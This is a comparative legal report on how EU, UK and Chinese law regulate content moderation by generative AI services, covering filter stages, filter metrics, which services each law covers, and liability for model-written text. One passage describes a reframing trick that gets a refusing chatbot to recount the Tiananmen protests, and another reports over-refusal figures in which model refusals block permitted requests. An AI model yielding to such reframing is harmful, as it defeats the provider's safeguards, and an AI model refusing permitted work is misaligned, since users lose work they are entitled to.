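# How EU, UK and Chinese law regulate content moderation in generative AI

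## The parts of a moderation system and the four bodies of law

Content moderation means detecting unlawful or rule-breaking content and acting on it. On a social network, that content is what users post. Providers of generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators, check both the requests and files that users send and the text, images, audio or video that the model produces. They do this mostly with automated tools, partly to enforce their own usage rules and partly because the law requires it. This report compares requirements from the EU's Digital Services Act, the EU's AI Act, the UK's Online Safety Act and China's rules on generative AI. Only the Chinese rules were originally written for generative AI. The other three apply to it through categories that legislators first drew up for platforms, search engines or AI products in general, which causes much of the legal difficulty.

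### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks an image generator to show her drunk at a party. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which describes the product's testing and safeguards, gives a fairly complete account of how the system handles such a request.

The first safeguard, filtering the training data, comes long before the request. OpenAI uses classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories, to reduce explicit material in its training data. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that a model that has not learned from abuse images should not develop the ability to make them. According to Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Chinese industry analysts call this idea "safe in, safe out". Filtering can't prevent every harmful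 image, because a model can combine things it learned separately from harmless pictures. It could make the requested picture even if its training data showed neither this colleague nor anyone drunk at that party. Filtering also reduces the amount of training data. Bit Wise quotes an April 2024 article in which the Chinese technology company Alibaba argued for lighter control of training data and more restrictions on outputs.

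The next part is the input filter, a tool that checks the user's prompt before the model answers. In Images 2.5, a language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies. A second model then examines the text and the uploaded photograph together, because an edit can be malicious even when neither is malicious alone. OpenAI calls the first check an "upstream refusal", but it works as an input filter because a separate tool rejects the request before the image model receives it. Input filters are good at catching openly stated harmful intentions and illegal uploads, but do badly when harmless wording leads to a harmful result.

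A refusal in the proper sense is the model itself declining to answer because of its training or instructions. The model can take the whole conversation into account, but the user can also argue with it. Bit Wise gives an invented example in which a chatbot declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, then recounts them when the user asks for the "false narratives" of foreign media. Bit Wise adds that such a simple trick does not work on commercial Chinese chatbots, which usually close the chat after a refusal. Models also refuse some permitted requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that adding model refusals to the filters raised the share of safe outcomes from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permitted requests that the system correctly accepted from 94.1% to 85.6%.

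If the model produces the picture, an output filter checks it before the user sees it. This is the only check on the actual result, and it can stop an image that the prompt gave no reason to expect. It cannot establish facts outside the image, such as whether the colleague agreed to the joke. Speed also limits output filtering. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the company's most thorough safety model is too slow to examine everything, so smaller classifiers select what it assesses. In some cases the larger model runs while the user is already receiving the answer. One reader of Bit Wise's explainer described what this looks like in the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which began a reply on a sensitive subject and then deleted all of it.

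An image that passes receives a label. OpenAI attaches metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, and embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Neither blocks the image, but both help later viewers find out that the party never happened, if someone checks for them.

The remaining stages are human review and sanctions against users. Under OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, staff may review flagged content, and sanctions range from warnings to account closure. In child-safety cases, human experts look only at what a classifier has flagged, so they will not find what it missed unless someone reports it. OpenAI bans users who try to generate or upload child sexual abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such cases. It made 126,597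 such reports from January to June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Bans stop repeated misuse better than first attempts, and some banned users return with new accounts.

A social network does not make the posts it moderates. It receives finished content, shows it to many people, and can then reduce its reach or remove it, often after a viewer complains. In a private chat with an AI model, the only viewer is usually the person who asked for the content, who rarely complains about it. Removing the content afterwards achieves little once the user has a copy, but the provider can act before the content exists and can retrain the model that makes it. Many companies now moderate both generated content and content that users share. OpenAI, for example, also removes posts from its developer forum, restricts the visibility of custom chatbots in its store, and decides what appears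 in a feed where users publish their creations.

### Measuring a filter

Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of all items of the targeted kind that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are of that kind. A false positive is an acceptable item that the filter flags, and many false positives mean low precision.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) measured recall separately for the prompt check and the image check. Testers used prompts written to produce forbidden images, and an automated grader identified which of the resulting images broke the rules. The product has an instant mode and a "thinking" mode that reasons before it generates an image.

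| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Recall of the prompt check alone | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Recall of the image check alone | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall of both together | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Rule-breaking images missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Safe outcomes, as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The two checks overlap a good deal, but in instant mode the prompt check caught 60 images that the image check missed. The last row matters more for the law, because it shows that the same product would get different results from a legal test of its filters and a legal test of its outputs. In thinking mode the filters missed a larger share of bad images, but the overall result was just as safe because that mode produced fewer bad images to begin with. OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into harmless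 pictures.

How much the system relies on its filters also depends on the subject. In the tests of the main Images 2.5 model, 10.4% of prompts designed to elicit sexual images led to a safe picture, and the filters blocked 89.1%. For political prompts, 90.4% led to a safe picture and the filters blocked 9.2%. Across all subjects, 1.09% of the hostile prompts produced an unsafe image that would have reached the user. Ordinary users seldom write such prompts, so these figures do not measure the failure rate in daily use.

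Neither system card gives a figure for precision, which depends heavily on how rare the targeted content is. If 100 of 10,000 requests are unlawful, a filter that catches 96 of them and flags 2% of the acceptable requests will stop 198 acceptable requests. Its recall is 96%, and its precision is about 33%.

Hash matching avoids much of this problem by looking for particular files instead of a type of content. It computes a digital fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal files. Perceptual hash matching, a variant that Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* timeline describes, also finds files that closely resemble a known one. For a generative service, the technique is most useful on uploads. OpenAI, for example, has caught users who upload abuse images and ask the model to describe them. Hash matching is of little use on newly generated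 images, because no database contains them yet. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, therefore lists classifiers for unseen material alongside the hash lists.

### The four bodies of law

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates the services of intermediaries, which are businesses that transmit, store or publish information that other people provide. They include hosting companies, online platforms and search engines. Article 1, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions*, sets the aim of a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment" that respects fundamental rights. The Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Other EU and national laws define which content is illegal, and the Act regulates how services deal with it. National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators share enforcement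 with the European Commission, which supervises the largest services. The Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a search engine on 31 August 2026, as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* describes.

The AI Act regulates AI systems, and the general-purpose models that developers build into them, as products. Its purpose is to keep AI on the EU market safe and compatible with fundamental rights. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages since, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The law firm Cobalt sets out the timetable as amended in July 2026. Duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and transparency duties, including machine-readable marking of AI output, on 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking.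 A new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent began to apply that day. Most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, will follow in December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest.

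Britain's Online Safety Act also regulates services, but its duties depend on the content users may encounter there. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons briefing, describes its purpose as protecting people from illegal and harmful content. Companies must run systems and processes that protect all users from illegal material and under-18s from a wider range of harmful material. The regulator is Ofcom, which also oversees broadcasting and telecoms. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act covers user-to-user services (where one user can encounter content from another), search services, and services that publish pornography. The Act became law on 26 October 2023. Its first codes on illegal content came into force in March 2025 and those on protecting children in July 2025. Woodhouse expects full implementation by mid-2027.

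China's central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. The Measures took effect that August. They apply to services offered to the public in China and regulate the content those services generate much more directly than the European laws do. Their stated aims are to develop the technology and to protect national security and the public interest. The main control is a filing requirement, under which a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must submit the service and a safety assessment to the authorities before public launch.

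### Binding and recommended documents

Regulators have supplemented these laws with further documents, not all of which are binding. The two EU regulations apply directly to companies in every member state, and the Online Safety Act is a statute. The Interim Measures rank below laws passed by the Chinese legislature but also bind providers. Detailed rules that a statute empowers an authority to make are binding too, such as the Commission's implementing regulation on the format of moderation reports. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* follows the templates in that regulation. The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets the law but create no new duties.

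UK codes of practice sit in between. The *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes*, from the government's technology department (DSIT), sets out their effect. A provider that takes all the relevant measures in a code counts as having met the corresponding duty. A provider may choose other measures, but must record them and be able to show that they work equally well. Departing from a code is not in itself a breach, although courts and Ofcom must take the code into account. Hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent has been a measure in the codes since 30 September 2026. When Ofcom opened investigations into two adult services on 26 October, it asked, among other things, whether they had used hash matching for this purpose or any alternative.

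Codes also take time to gain that force. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025), updated with its final decisions on 16 November 2026, recommends that certain services use proactive technology, meaning automated tools that look for harmful content without waiting for a report. These tools should detect abuse images that are not yet in any database. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, put the new code and related amendments before Parliament the same day. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom then issues them. As of December 2026, they are not yet in force.

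EU codes of practice carry less legal weight than UK codes. The code on marking AI-generated content, published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary, and Cobalt describes it as a reference point for demonstrating compliance. A signatory gets a recognised way to argue that it complies, but not the statutory guarantee that comes with following a UK code.

Chinese national standards have the prefix GB if they are mandatory, such as GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI-generated content, and GB/T if they are recommended. The most important standard for moderation, GB/T 45654-2025 on the basic safety of generative AI services, is recommended and therefore formally voluntary. Providers must still complete a filing, however, and the standard describes what it should contain. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the translation published by the American research centre CSET, states in its introduction that the standard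 supports filing, testing and evaluation, and in its scope clause that the supervising authorities can also use it as a reference. Bit Wise, based on the 2024 draft, lists three items that providers hand in: the rules for annotating training data, the list of blocked keywords and the set of test questions.

Meeting the standard does not guarantee approval either. The authorities run their own tests before launch, and provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration often expect higher scores than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services. But providers run the standard's tests themselves, and an anonymous technology worker cited by Bit Wise believes that companies can hide non-compliant training data. CSET also doubts that the stricter provisions are enforceable while Chinese developers compete so hard and release models so quickly. The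 standard is probably most effective when officials can check compliance by questioning the chatbot, and least effective when they have to rely on the provider's paperwork.

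## Which generative AI services are covered

A provider has to moderate content only under the laws that cover its service. The four laws define coverage so differently that the same chatbot can fall into the strictest tier of one and entirely outside another.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act divides intermediary services into those that transmit information, those that store it briefly to speed up transmission ("caching"), and those that store it at a user's request ("hosting"). An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public. Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter a query on any subject and search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language. The results can take any format. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) point out in *Between search and platform* that the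 Act never states which of the three kinds a search engine is.

Search engines and platforms of any size can fall under the Act, although small companies are exempt from most of the duties for platforms. The strictest tier starts at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. For a search engine, the count includes people who submit a query and see indexed information in response, so someone who only chats with the model should not count. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024 and reported an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users of that feature for the six months to September 2025. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the figure had risen to 159.1 million by the time of the designation, about three and a half times the threshold.

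The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Its press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts in several ways, including by searching the web. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot in this tier, which now contains 28 services. The Commission's announcement gives the services four months from notification, "by January 2027", to meet additional duties such as assessing systemic risks. Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) instead give the end of November, which is only three months after the designation. The general duties for search engines already apply. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission and OpenAI, in its transparency reports, have treated ChatGPT as subject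 to them since 2024.

#### Is a chatbot a search engine?

The wording of Article 3(j) favours the Commission. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), written before the designation, argues that a search engine does not have to return a list of links, because the definition allows results in any format. Recital 119 of the AI Act also supports this reading. It describes one way of providing an online search engine as a chatbot that searches the web, combines the results with information it already has and produces a single answer. Recitals are not binding, and this one comes from a later law, but the same institutions adopted both laws and the description fits ChatGPT closely.

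Gaps in ChatGPT's results, where publishers have kept their sites out, also matter little to whether it counts as a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse observe that even Google, which is undoubtedly a search engine, indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. If generating answers disqualified a service, Google and Bing would gradually be losing their status as search engines too, since they now put generated summaries above their links.

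Verfassungsblog also cites in support the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine the social network X, in which the Commission looked at what a company does rather than its formal classification. However, the Commission was interpreting the word "provider", so the decision has little bearing on search engines. No court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI when Verfassungsblog published its argument.

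The main objection to classifying ChatGPT as a search engine is that a search engine helps people find what others have published, while a chatbot writes its own text. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, describes ChatGPT as part search engine, part platform and part something closer to a publisher. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which reports his view, argues that no existing category fits the publishing part. This is a good reason to doubt that the search label covers everything ChatGPT does, but a weaker reason to deny that ChatGPT is a search engine when it searches the web and links to what it finds.

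Another, more technical difficulty is that a search engine must be an intermediary service. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it is a hosting service because it stores users' queries to improve and personalise results. It is not obvious that users ask for this storage, since most want an answer and would be content if the company deleted the query afterwards. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that modern search cannot work as users expect without retaining queries. The dispute is older than chatbots and has not stopped the Commission from designating Google Search and Bing, so it is unlikely to exclude ChatGPT from the Act.

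#### Is it also a platform?

Lorente and Gardhouse consider ChatGPT a hybrid of search engine and platform. Their main evidence is "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot that users set up for a particular purpose and can publish for others. Publishing them resembles an app store more than a search engine. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people in the EU use custom GPTs, or whether they would reach 45 million users on their own.

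The "safe harbour" for platforms protects a company from liability only for content that its users provided, whatever the Commission calls the service. ChatGPT could therefore be a platform for the custom GPTs that its users publish without OpenAI gaining protection for everything the model writes. The Next Web warns that calling a chatbot a platform could suggest that the model's answers are also somebody else's content.

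How a company packages its chatbot also matters. Before the designation, a Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*) that ChatGPT was like a search engine because it can direct users to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok. Regulators would more naturally reach such a chatbot through the network's own designation.

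#### Chat without search

Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries and answers the rest from the model alone. They argue that answering from the model is also a kind of search, because training compresses patterns from much of the internet into the model, which can then answer questions on almost any subject. They cite Hernandez and colleagues, who found that a simple linear calculation on a model's internal state approximates how it retrieves many facts.

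This evidence shows that models store facts, but encyclopedias also store facts and are not search engines. Article 3(j) requires a search of websites, and a model that relies only on its training does not search any. Recital 119 also describes only chatbots that perform searches. On the current wording, a chatbot with no search function is therefore probably not a search engine, even if it looks like one to users.

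Vermeulen and Lemoine offer a more modest argument for covering ChatGPT's ordinary conversations. Under Article 34(1), a designated service must assess risks from its design and functioning and its "related systems". The chat function could be such a system, since it shares an interface with search and a user can move between them within one conversation. The Commission's press release also mentions a power to examine related systems "where applicable", but does not name the chat function as one.

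Vermeulen and Lemoine themselves note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Politico, suggests that a request for the names of candidates in a local election should be covered, while a conversation about whom to vote for might not be. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, fears that the strictest duties will not cover emotional dependency and manipulative design. The full designation decision was not yet public when The Next Web published its analysis, so nobody could check how the Commission had defined what was covered.

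The related-system argument is strongest when a conversation mixes search and chat. Someone may ask about the candidates, read a summary of their websites and then ask which one suits them, and assessing the risks of only the first two steps would be artificial. The argument is harder to make for someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening about loneliness without needing a search, the kind of use that worries Schaldemose.

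A chatbot or image generator that is not part of a designated service may still be a hosting service because it stores prompts and uploaded files. Lorente and Gardhouse take this view of ChatGPT's stored prompts. The provider would then be subject to the Act's basic rules for hosts, but those rules concern information from users, and it is doubtful that they extend to the model's answers.

### The UK Online Safety Act

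The British test has no minimum number of users, but Woodhouse notes that a user-to-user service must have links with the UK. The most familiar way for a generative AI service to fall under the Act is by letting users share content with each other. A chatbot can be part of a social network, or its own app can let people share what they generate. In an open letter to online services in November 2024, Ofcom also included services on which users create chatbots and make them available to others. Ofcom explains that a picture generated elsewhere and posted on a social network counts as user content there, just as a photograph would.

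A generative AI service can also be covered by British law as a search service, a category that is broader than its EU equivalent. A service qualifies if it lets users search more than one website or database. A legal chatbot that searches a handful of case-law databases could therefore qualify in Britain, but it would fail the EU test of searching, in principle, all websites. Like EU law, British law has a problem with mixed services. The British search duties concern content that people encounter in or through search results, and it is not obvious how far that includes an answer the chatbot writes without searching.

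Under the remaining route, a provider whose chatbot can generate pornographic images, video or audio must use highly effective age checks to prevent children from accessing them. This route does not impose the Act's general duties on illegal content, so a provider could be required to check its users' ages but not to assess the risk that its chatbot helps someone commit fraud.

The Act does not cover a chatbot if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) lists certain companion chatbots and image, video, audio and code generators among the services currently not covered. These criteria have little to do with risk, since two companies could offer the same model, with the same tendency to encourage self-harm,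 and only the one that had added web search would have duties on illegal content. When Ofcom investigated X over images made with Grok, the same limit meant it could not examine the standalone Grok service in the same way.

#### The power to close the gap

The government acknowledged the problem on 2 March 2026 in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), calling the Act's application to generative AI "uneven" and proposing a power to change it by regulations. It argued that regulations would let it act quickly while leaving time to consult on new risks. Parliament included the power in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April.

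The power is in a new section 216A of the Online Safety Act. The section defines an "AI service" as an internet service that can generate AI content, even if only part of the service does so and however little of its content is AI-generated. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* predicts that this definition will bring in a much wider range of chatbots. The definition would also include an online photo editor with one generative AI feature, so the government will need to decide which services to leave out. Section 216A lets it exempt particular kinds of service or apply different rules to them. The regulations can also cover services based abroad if they have links with the UK.

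The regulations can address a more limited range of harms. They must concern illegal AI-generated content or the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", a list of serious crimes in the Online Safety Act. Section 216A makes available the duties on illegal content and related duties on fraudulent advertising and reporting child sexual abuse material, but it does not list the separate duties to protect children from harmful but legal material. The regulations could cover a companion app that encourages a teenager to attempt suicide, because encouraging suicide is a crime, but probably not one that makes a teenager miserable and dependent without any illegal content.

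Within those limits, ministers can impose stricter duties on AI services than the Act imposes on social networks. Some existing duties apply only to "priority" illegal content, but for AI services the regulations can extend them to all illegal content.

The power has been in force since April, but it places no duties on providers until the government makes regulations. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use the power, which closes on 26 January 2027. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) says the consultation asks which services to cover and what to require of them. The consultation includes image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (Reuters, 2026) reports that ministers have decided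 to close the gap, propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom, and want views on how to proceed.

The government plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. The Crime and Policing Act requires a progress report by 31 December 2026 unless draft regulations come first. For now, the Online Safety Act does not regulate a standalone chatbot that meets Ofcom's three conditions.

### The AI Act

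Coverage under the AI Act depends on a company's role in supplying or using the technology, not on whether a chatbot searches the web or lets users share content. A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even if the product is free. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A newspaper that illustrates articles with an image generator is a deployer, but someone who makes birthday cards with the same tool for personal use has no duties under the Act.

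A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform many different tasks and that developers can build into many products. The Act distinguishes the model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components, such as a chat window. OpenAI is the provider of both for ChatGPT, because it makes the models and sells the finished product. If a start-up builds a companion app on OpenAI's model, the start-up is the provider of the app and OpenAI remains the provider of the model.

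The two companies control different moderation safeguards. OpenAI can train the model to refuse requests, while the start-up chooses the characters, writes their instructions and decides whether to add its own filters.

The definition of a general-purpose model leaves borderline cases unclear, so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a rule of thumb. A model generally qualifies if training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Large image generators can therefore qualify even though they only make pictures, but a large model that can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

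The Act also applies to companies outside the EU that place systems or models on the EU market, and to some whose systems' output is used in the EU. It has no minimum number of users. It therefore covers generative AI more broadly than the other two European laws, but being covered does not by itself oblige a provider to block unlawful content. The provider of an ordinary chatbot, for example, may have to mark its output as AI-generated but have no general duty to check whether that output is lawful.

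The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. Providers of open-source general-purpose models without systemic risk are exempt from some documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

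### The Chinese measures

China's Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A provider does not need to have made the model, and may offer the service through a programming interface. The Measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They therefore do not cover a bank's internal assistant, though they probably cover its chatbot for customers.

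The Chinese rules cover standalone chatbots, since a one-to-one conversation with a model is the typical case they regulate. They can also cover services from abroad. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can ask other agencies to take technical measures against it.

Article 17 limits the filing requirement to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from older internet regulation. Rules from 2018 applied it to forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, livestreams and any other service that gives the public a channel to express opinions or could mobilise people to act.

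A private conversation with a chatbot does not fit that list well, since nobody else sees what the user writes. But the authorities have interpreted the phrase broadly, and their published lists of filed services include general chatbots as well as specialised tools for medicine, education and law. A company planning a public chatbot in China would be unwise to assume that its product is too harmless to need a filing.

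Apps built on somebody else's model have an easier procedure if they directly use a model that has already completed a filing. The provider registers the app with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration. A developer who picks an unfiled foreign model cannot use this procedure. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration also published draft rules for services, such as companion apps, that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally.

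### Five cases

The table applies the four laws to five invented services. The first four are available to the public in the EU, the UK and mainland China, and none of them can generate pornography. The chatbots and the image generator do not let users share anything inside the service. The fifth is a model that anyone can download and run on their own computer.

| Service | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act | AI Act | Chinese measures |
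|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Search engine; strictest tier possible from 45 million monthly search users | Search service | Company is provider of the system, and of the model if it made it | Covered; filing very likely |
| Chatbot without search | Probably not a search engine; perhaps a host for prompts and uploads | Outside for now; planned regulations could include it | Same as above | Covered; filing very likely |
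| Image generator | Perhaps a host for prompts and uploads | Outside for now; planned regulations could include it | Same as above; a large image model can be general-purpose | Covered; filing likely |
| Companion app with characters that users create and share | Online platform for the shared characters; small companies have fewer duties | User-to-user service | App company is provider of the system; model provider may be another company | Covered; filing, or registration if it uses a filed model |
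| Downloadable model | Model itself is not an intermediary service; the website offering it may be | Outside; a service built on it may be covered | Developer is provider if the model is general-purpose; lighter duties if open-source | Unclear for publication alone; covered once someone offers it as a public service |

Small changes to a product can move it between these categories. If the image generator adds a public gallery, it becomes a user-to-user service in Britain and probably a platform in the EU. If it can make pornographic images, its provider needs age checks in Britain even without the gallery. The companion app could leave the British user-to-user category by offering only its own characters, although its conversations would be as private as before and perhaps as harmful. Neither adding the gallery nor removing users' shared characters would affect whether the AI Act or the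 Chinese measures apply.

Downloadable models are the hardest case for laws that regulate services. Once someone has downloaded a model, there may be no provider that could filter their prompts or close their account. The planned British regulations are unlikely to change this, because section 216A defines an AI service as an internet service, and a model running on a laptop is not one. Someone who puts the same model on a public website may become the provider of a covered service, even if they did not help train it. Only the AI Act clearly places duties on the original developer for releasing the model itself.

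## Whether a model's output counts as user content

Platform law assumes that users supply content and companies store, rank or remove it, but a chatbot provider supplies much of the content itself. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a local builder has a conviction for fraud, and she posts a screenshot of the answer on a social network. In EU and UK law, the post has a different status from the private answer, even though the words are the same. The difference matters much less under the Chinese rules.

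### Article 3(t) and the output filter

Article 3(t) of the Digital Services Act defines content moderation as activities by providers of intermediary services, "whether automated or not", that aim in particular at "detecting, identifying and addressing" illegal content or information that breaks the provider's terms. The content or information must be "provided by recipients of the service" (Council of the EU, 2022). The definition includes removing or demoting content and suspending a user's account.

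The words about recipients support an argument that filtering a model's own output is not content moderation under the Act:

1. Content moderation concerns information that recipients of the service provide.
2. A recipient is a person or organisation that uses the service, and a model is neither.
3. In a chat, the user provides the prompt and the model writes the answer.
4. An output filter checks the answer.
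5. An output filter therefore does not carry out content moderation.

Whether a model's output counts as user content depends mainly on who provides it. Hacker and colleagues, whom Lorente and Gardhouse quote, argue that users request information through prompts but "can hardly be said to provide" it. The legal scholars Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo agree in *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that only the prompt comes from the user.

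If the argument is right, it has odd results. Article 14 requires providers to explain their moderation tools in their terms, and Article 15 requires most of them to report on moderation every year, including error rates. The provider of an image generator would have to explain and report on how it checks prompts and uploads but not how it checks the finished picture, although the two checks work as one system. Users' rights to reasons and appeal raise a similar problem.

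Accepting the argument would not make the answer about the builder lawful. Article 3(h) defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, whoever wrote it. A designated service's duty to assess the risk of spreading illegal content therefore does not depend on Article 3(t).

One reply is that the prompt shapes the output and sometimes supplies nearly all of it. If the user had typed her own accusation against the builder and asked for a translation, the accusation would have come from her. Much of an edited photograph also comes from the user. But she only asked a question, and the model added the conviction. The Act does not specify how much a user must contribute before the output counts as hers.

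Others point out that when she posts a screenshot of the answer, she provides it to the social network, whose filters then clearly fall under Article 3(t). This does not change the status of the chatbot's filter, which checked the answer before she had provided it to anyone.

Sharing inside the chatbot service is a harder case. ChatGPT users can create a link that lets anyone with it read a conversation. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that this is not yet dissemination to the public, because ChatGPT has no searchable public directory of shared conversations. But Article 3(t) does not require public dissemination. A user who asks OpenAI to store and share a conversation arguably provides all of it, including the model's answers. If so, disabling the link would be content moderation, even if blocking the same answer before the user shared it would not have been.

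One could also argue that the filter belongs to ChatGPT's search service, which is an intermediary service and may return results in any format. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Bassini finds some merit in this argument but warns that compiling other people's content is hard to distinguish from editorial work.

The search argument shows that an intermediary runs the filter, but not that recipients of the service provided the content being filtered. Website owners might count as recipients, because Article 3(b) includes people who use a service to make information accessible. They would then have provided the statements ChatGPT takes from their pages, but not a criminal conviction that appears on none of those pages.

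A broader argument for including output filters relies on the law's purpose. Botero Arcila (2023), in *Is it a Platform?*, argued that many risks of language models are risks to the information ecosystem, and that Europe should initially address them with existing content moderation law. The phrase "in particular" in Article 3(t) leaves some room for this broad reading, but the measures the article lists all affect users' information or their ability to provide it. The narrow reading fits the text better when the model composes the answer, while the broad one is more convincing for translations, edits and shared conversations.

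### Liability for text the model wrote

Articles 4 to 6 protect intermediaries from liability for information their users provide. If a provider loses this protection, other EU or national law determines who is liable, so the provider may still win its case.

| Exemption | Protected activity | Main conditions | Problem for a model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, "mere conduit" | Transmitting a user's information | Provider does not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or select or change the information | The provider's model composes the information |
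| Article 5, caching | Storing a user's information briefly to speed up its transmission to others | Provider does not change the information, and removes its copy on learning that the original is gone | The answer is new text, not a temporary copy |
| Article 6, hosting | Storing a user's information at the user's request | Provider does not know of the illegal content, or removes it quickly after finding out | The user did not provide the answer |

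The best argument for treating the provider as neutral is that nobody at the company chose the sentence about the builder or could have predicted it. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that EU courts ask whether an intermediary played a "neutral" or an "active" role. Recital 18 of the Act links neutrality to "merely technical and automatic processing".

But the recital refers to automatic processing of information that the user provided, and it expressly excludes information from the provider itself from the exemptions, so automation alone is not enough to qualify. Hacker and colleagues also cite *L'Oréal v eBay*, in which the EU's Court of Justice found that a platform can lose its neutral position by promoting users' offers. A provider whose model writes the text is much more involved than a platform that promotes users' offers.

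Under Article 7, an intermediary does not lose a liability exemption merely because it uses filters to look for illegal content in good faith and with care. However, the article does not create an exemption for text that Articles 4 to 6 do not cover.

#### The German rulings

German courts have begun to apply these ideas to AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows with its search results. In LG München I (2026), a publishing house and its subsidiary sought an injunction against Google. Searches for the publisher together with the German word for "scam" had produced summaries that falsely linked it to dubious companies. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically and was responsible only after someone notified it of an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026, the Munich court rejected this defence, denied Google the Act's exemptions and prohibited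 it from repeating most of the statements.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) describes the reasoning. The overviews had their own wording and structure, and began with "Yes" in response to the query. They also contained claims found in none of the linked pages, and the first article cited did not mention the publishers. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims those sites had never made. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, people harmed by less obvious falsehoods would have no adequate remedy.

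Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers. The court replied that readers may take a self-contained statement at face value, and that an overview would be far less useful if they had to check it link by link. It added that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting their authors.

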